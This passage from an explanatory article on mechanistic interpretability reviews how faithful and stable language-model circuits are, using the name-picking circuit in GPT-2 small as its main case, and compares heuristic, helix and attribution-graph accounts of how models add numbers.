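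Some of the differences arise because the tests address different questions. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Those averages still indicate that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to explain why the model writes "Anna" and not "Tom". If researchers set activations to zero, the circuit also has to explain why the model writes a name at all. On van Fraassen's account, a why-question depends on a set of alternatives, and here the choice of ablation fixes that set.

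Miller and colleagues show the same thing with a transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which never change between inputs. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but can be left out if activations are replaced with those from another input, which preserves it. Three automated search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this transformer, but they found exactly the correct circuit once the researchers defined it using the same kind of ablation as the search methods.

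More worryingly, the circuit's score varied enormously between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues suspected that the circuit matched the model on average only because very high and very low scores cancelled out. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) give a less worrying explanation of the extremes in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. The score is a ratio, so it becomes huge when the model barely prefers either name. If the model's preference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the score is 2,100%, although the circuit is off by only 0.2. A larger error of 1 gives a score of 75% when the model's preference is 4 and the circuit's is 3.

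Wu and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small and another small model on three tasks, including this one. They tested circuits found by an automated search, so their result doesn't directly vindicate Wang and colleagues' circuit, but the arithmetic applies to any score of this kind.

### Three strict tests and a lenient one

The name-picking circuit also failed all three of the strictest tests that Shi and colleagues devised. One requires the circuit to outperform the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. This test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that always did very slightly worse than the model would fail it. Another requires that removing the circuit leaves a network whose performance is unrelated to the original model's. Leaving backup heads out of a circuit would be enough to make it fail this test.

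The third test checks for unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections without making it less faithful. This counts against the claim that every listed connection matters, but it hardly affects the three-step account of how the name gets to the output.

On a more lenient test, the circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. A random circuit of that size will usually lack something the task needs, so this is good evidence that Wang and colleagues found the important connections, although the comparison doesn't test what those connections carry.

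### Circuits found by automated search

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, but most later researchers use automated methods. A typical method estimates the importance of every connection on each prompt, averages the estimates and keeps the connections with the highest scores. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated such searches on resampled data for three tasks and three models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections.

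Changing the settings had a larger effect. On a task where a small Llama model must complete a date with a later year, two versions of the search found circuits with 10 and 28 connections. The circuits shared only 3 connections, yet each matched the model's answer about 80% of the time. The overlap was similarly low for the name-picking task, but those circuits disagreed with the model on about 70% of prompts. Two inaccurate circuits can easily differ, so that result is better evidence about the search than about the model.

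Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable results don't prove that a network has several equally good explanations, since noise in the estimates could also make results unstable. Wu and colleagues reduced some of that noise. The usual method changes the input gradually from one prompt to another and multiplies an activation's total change by the output's average sensitivity to it. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the process and then stays there, while the output's sensitivity to it is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. The activation changed the output by 2, but the usual method gives it a score of 1. The new method multiplies the change in each half by the sensitivity in that half and gets 2. Circuits found with the new method overlapped at least as much as those found with the usual one.

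Even with better estimates, the circuit found for a task still depended on how the task was phrased. When GPT-2 small chose between singular and plural verbs, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. The name-picking task also produced different circuits for different templates. Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

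They also tested the kind of sparse model in which Gao and colleagues found the quote-closing circuit, and again different templates for closing quotation marks used different circuits. These circuits overlapped more as the models became sparser, but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks, so it isn't clear that the models were converging on one method for each task.

Different connections can still carry out the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying. A better test is to find a circuit on one version of a task and run it on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports this test for four tasks in three models. Its versions of the name-picking task included sentences with three people and sentences in the passive voice.

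| Pairs of versions | Each circuit works on the other version | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name picking | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| All four tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The four pairs in the last column are the best evidence that models pick names in more than one way. The results that hold in only one direction are ambiguous, because one mechanism might include the other or the two might overlap. The test was fairly strict, since it counted any loss of faithfulness larger than the expected noise as a failure.

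Rai and colleagues also show why a high score could hide such differences. They searched for a single circuit on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object was in which box. The circuit recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the box questions. But circuits found on one task alone did badly on the other, and 98% of the mixed circuit's connections were also in at least one of those circuits. The search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit. Wang and colleagues averaged their score over 15 templates, so it can't rule out that their circuit also combines separate mechanisms.

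Together, the retests show which faults each kind of test can find.

| Test | Can it show that an account is incomplete? | Can it show that an account is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the circuit alone | Yes, if the missing parts are needed | Rarely, since wrong labels don't change the score |
| Remove the circuit from the model | Yes, if something else can do the task | Only if the account claims that nothing else can |
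| Remove one connection at a time | No | Yes, if the account claims that every connection matters |
| Change what a part carries, such as a name or its position | Seldom | Yes, if the account mislabels the part |
| Run the circuit on reworded prompts | Yes | Yes, if the account claims to cover the whole task |

By these standards, the account of how GPT-2 small picks a name is certainly incomplete, and it is wrong if it is meant to include only necessary connections. None of these retests contradicts the three main steps for the sentences that Wang and colleagues studied.

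### Heuristics or a helix

Researchers have proposed several accounts of how language models add, which may or may not conflict. Rai and colleagues tested addition only in Llama 3.1 8B, where three of the five pairs of addition problems transferred in both directions and two transferred in one. The model may therefore use many of the same parts however someone writes the sum, but these results don't show what those parts compute.

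Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models add by combining many rules of thumb. They used patching to find the parts of several models that matter for arithmetic. A few attention heads bring the two numbers to the last position, and later MLP layers produce the answer. Many of the important neurons in those layers respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer in a certain range or one that leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number, and raise the scores of the answers that fit. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every number from 90 to 99, and another to every number that ends in 5. For 36 + 59, both are active, and only 95 gets two points.

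Nikankin and colleagues tested their labels by removing the neurons whose patterns matched a particular sum. This reduced the model's accuracy on that sum more than removing other important neurons did, which supports the labels. But a neuron that responds to answers in the nineties must receive some information about the sum, and the list of patterns doesn't explain how the model computes that information from the two numbers.

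In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 with activations that roughly follow a formula with two kinds of terms. One term grows in proportion to the number, and the others go around circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The line from the first term combined with any one of these circles makes a helix. On the circle that repeats every 10, a number's position depends only on its last digit, so adding the angles for 36 and 59 gives the position for numbers that end in 5.

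On this account, attention heads bring both helices to the last position, MLP layers turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. This is a version of the clock algorithm for modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation by replacing real activations with values calculated from their formula, and found that the model could still use them to add. But they did not find out how the MLP layers combine the two helices. They suspect that the layers use trigonometric identities, which would make this a clock algorithm, but their explanation of that step is still a how-possibly explanation.

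### How an attribution graph works

Anthropic's researchers reached a third account with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features affect one another on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and Lindsey and colleagues apply it to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The method has five main steps:

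1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its features read the activations at one layer and predict what the MLP layers will add there and at every later layer. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it had 30 million features.
2. They put the transcoder in place of the model's MLP layers. The result is called the replacement model.
3. For one prompt, they fix the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values they had in the original model. They also add error terms, which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and position.
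4. With those values fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. The researchers draw these contributions as arrows.
5. They delete the weak arrows, group similar features by hand, and change some of the features in the original model to see whether the effects match the graph.

After step 3, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because the error terms correct the differences. Without error terms, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. The error terms also have no labels, so if a feature's total input is 6 and 1.5 of it comes from error terms, the graph leaves a quarter of that input unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on only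 about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths. One leads from features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 to features for a sum of about 92. The other leads from features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 to a feature that responds to that pair of digits, and then to features for sums ending in 5. If the approximate path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, 95 is the only answer that ends in 5. Some of the same features were active in quite different contexts, such as working out the year in which a journal published a particular volume, which makes it less likely that they respond only to prompts written as sums.

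The error terms show where a graph is incomplete, but a graph with small error terms can still be wrong. Cross-layer transcoders skipped intermediate steps in the toy model described earlier, and they could have done the same here. If Claude works out the last digit through an intermediate step that the transcoder skips, the error terms may be small, and changing the features at the start of the path could still have the expected effect on the answer. To detect the mistake, researchers would have to look for the missing step in the original model and intervene on it.

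### Do the accounts of addition conflict?

All three accounts include something that tracks the approximate size of the sum and something that tracks its last digit. In the helix, these are the straight line and the circle that repeats every 10. Among the heuristics, they are neurons for ranges and neurons for remainders. In Claude's graph, they are the two paths. A neuron that responds to a certain part of the circle would be active for sums ending in 5, so Nikankin and colleagues could label it a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe it with a cosine.

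None of the accounts requires the model to carry a one from the units to the tens, as people learn to do at school. This fits a finding by Sutter, Yao and colleagues that Llama 3.1 added almost as well after they removed the dimensions that seemed to hold the carried digit. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, which is probably not how it computed the answer.

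Each account also covers something that another leaves out. An attribution graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the heads find the two numbers, while the other researchers studied which heads move them. The helix describes the information that the heuristic neurons need. Claude's graph could differ from the other accounts because the models differ. But the heuristics and the helix were both found in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, so a difference between models can't explain how those two accounts differ.

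The accounts could conflict about the step that combines the two numbers. The graph suggests a lookup table with a separate entry for each pair of last digits, whereas rotation would use one rule for every pair. Researchers could test this by removing the features for 6 and 9 and then giving the model 16 + 29 and 37 + 58. If the model uses a lookup table, it should get the last digit of 16 + 29 wrong but the last digit of 37 + 58 right, although both answers end in 5. If every pair depends on the same rotation, it would be hard to damage one sum without damaging the other.

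Even that result might not decide between the two descriptions. A layer of neurons could carry out the rotation with each neuron handling a small range of angles. Removing a few neurons would then affect only some pairs of digits, as it would with a lookup table. Both descriptions could then be true, with "lookup table" describing the individual neurons and "rotation" describing what they do together.
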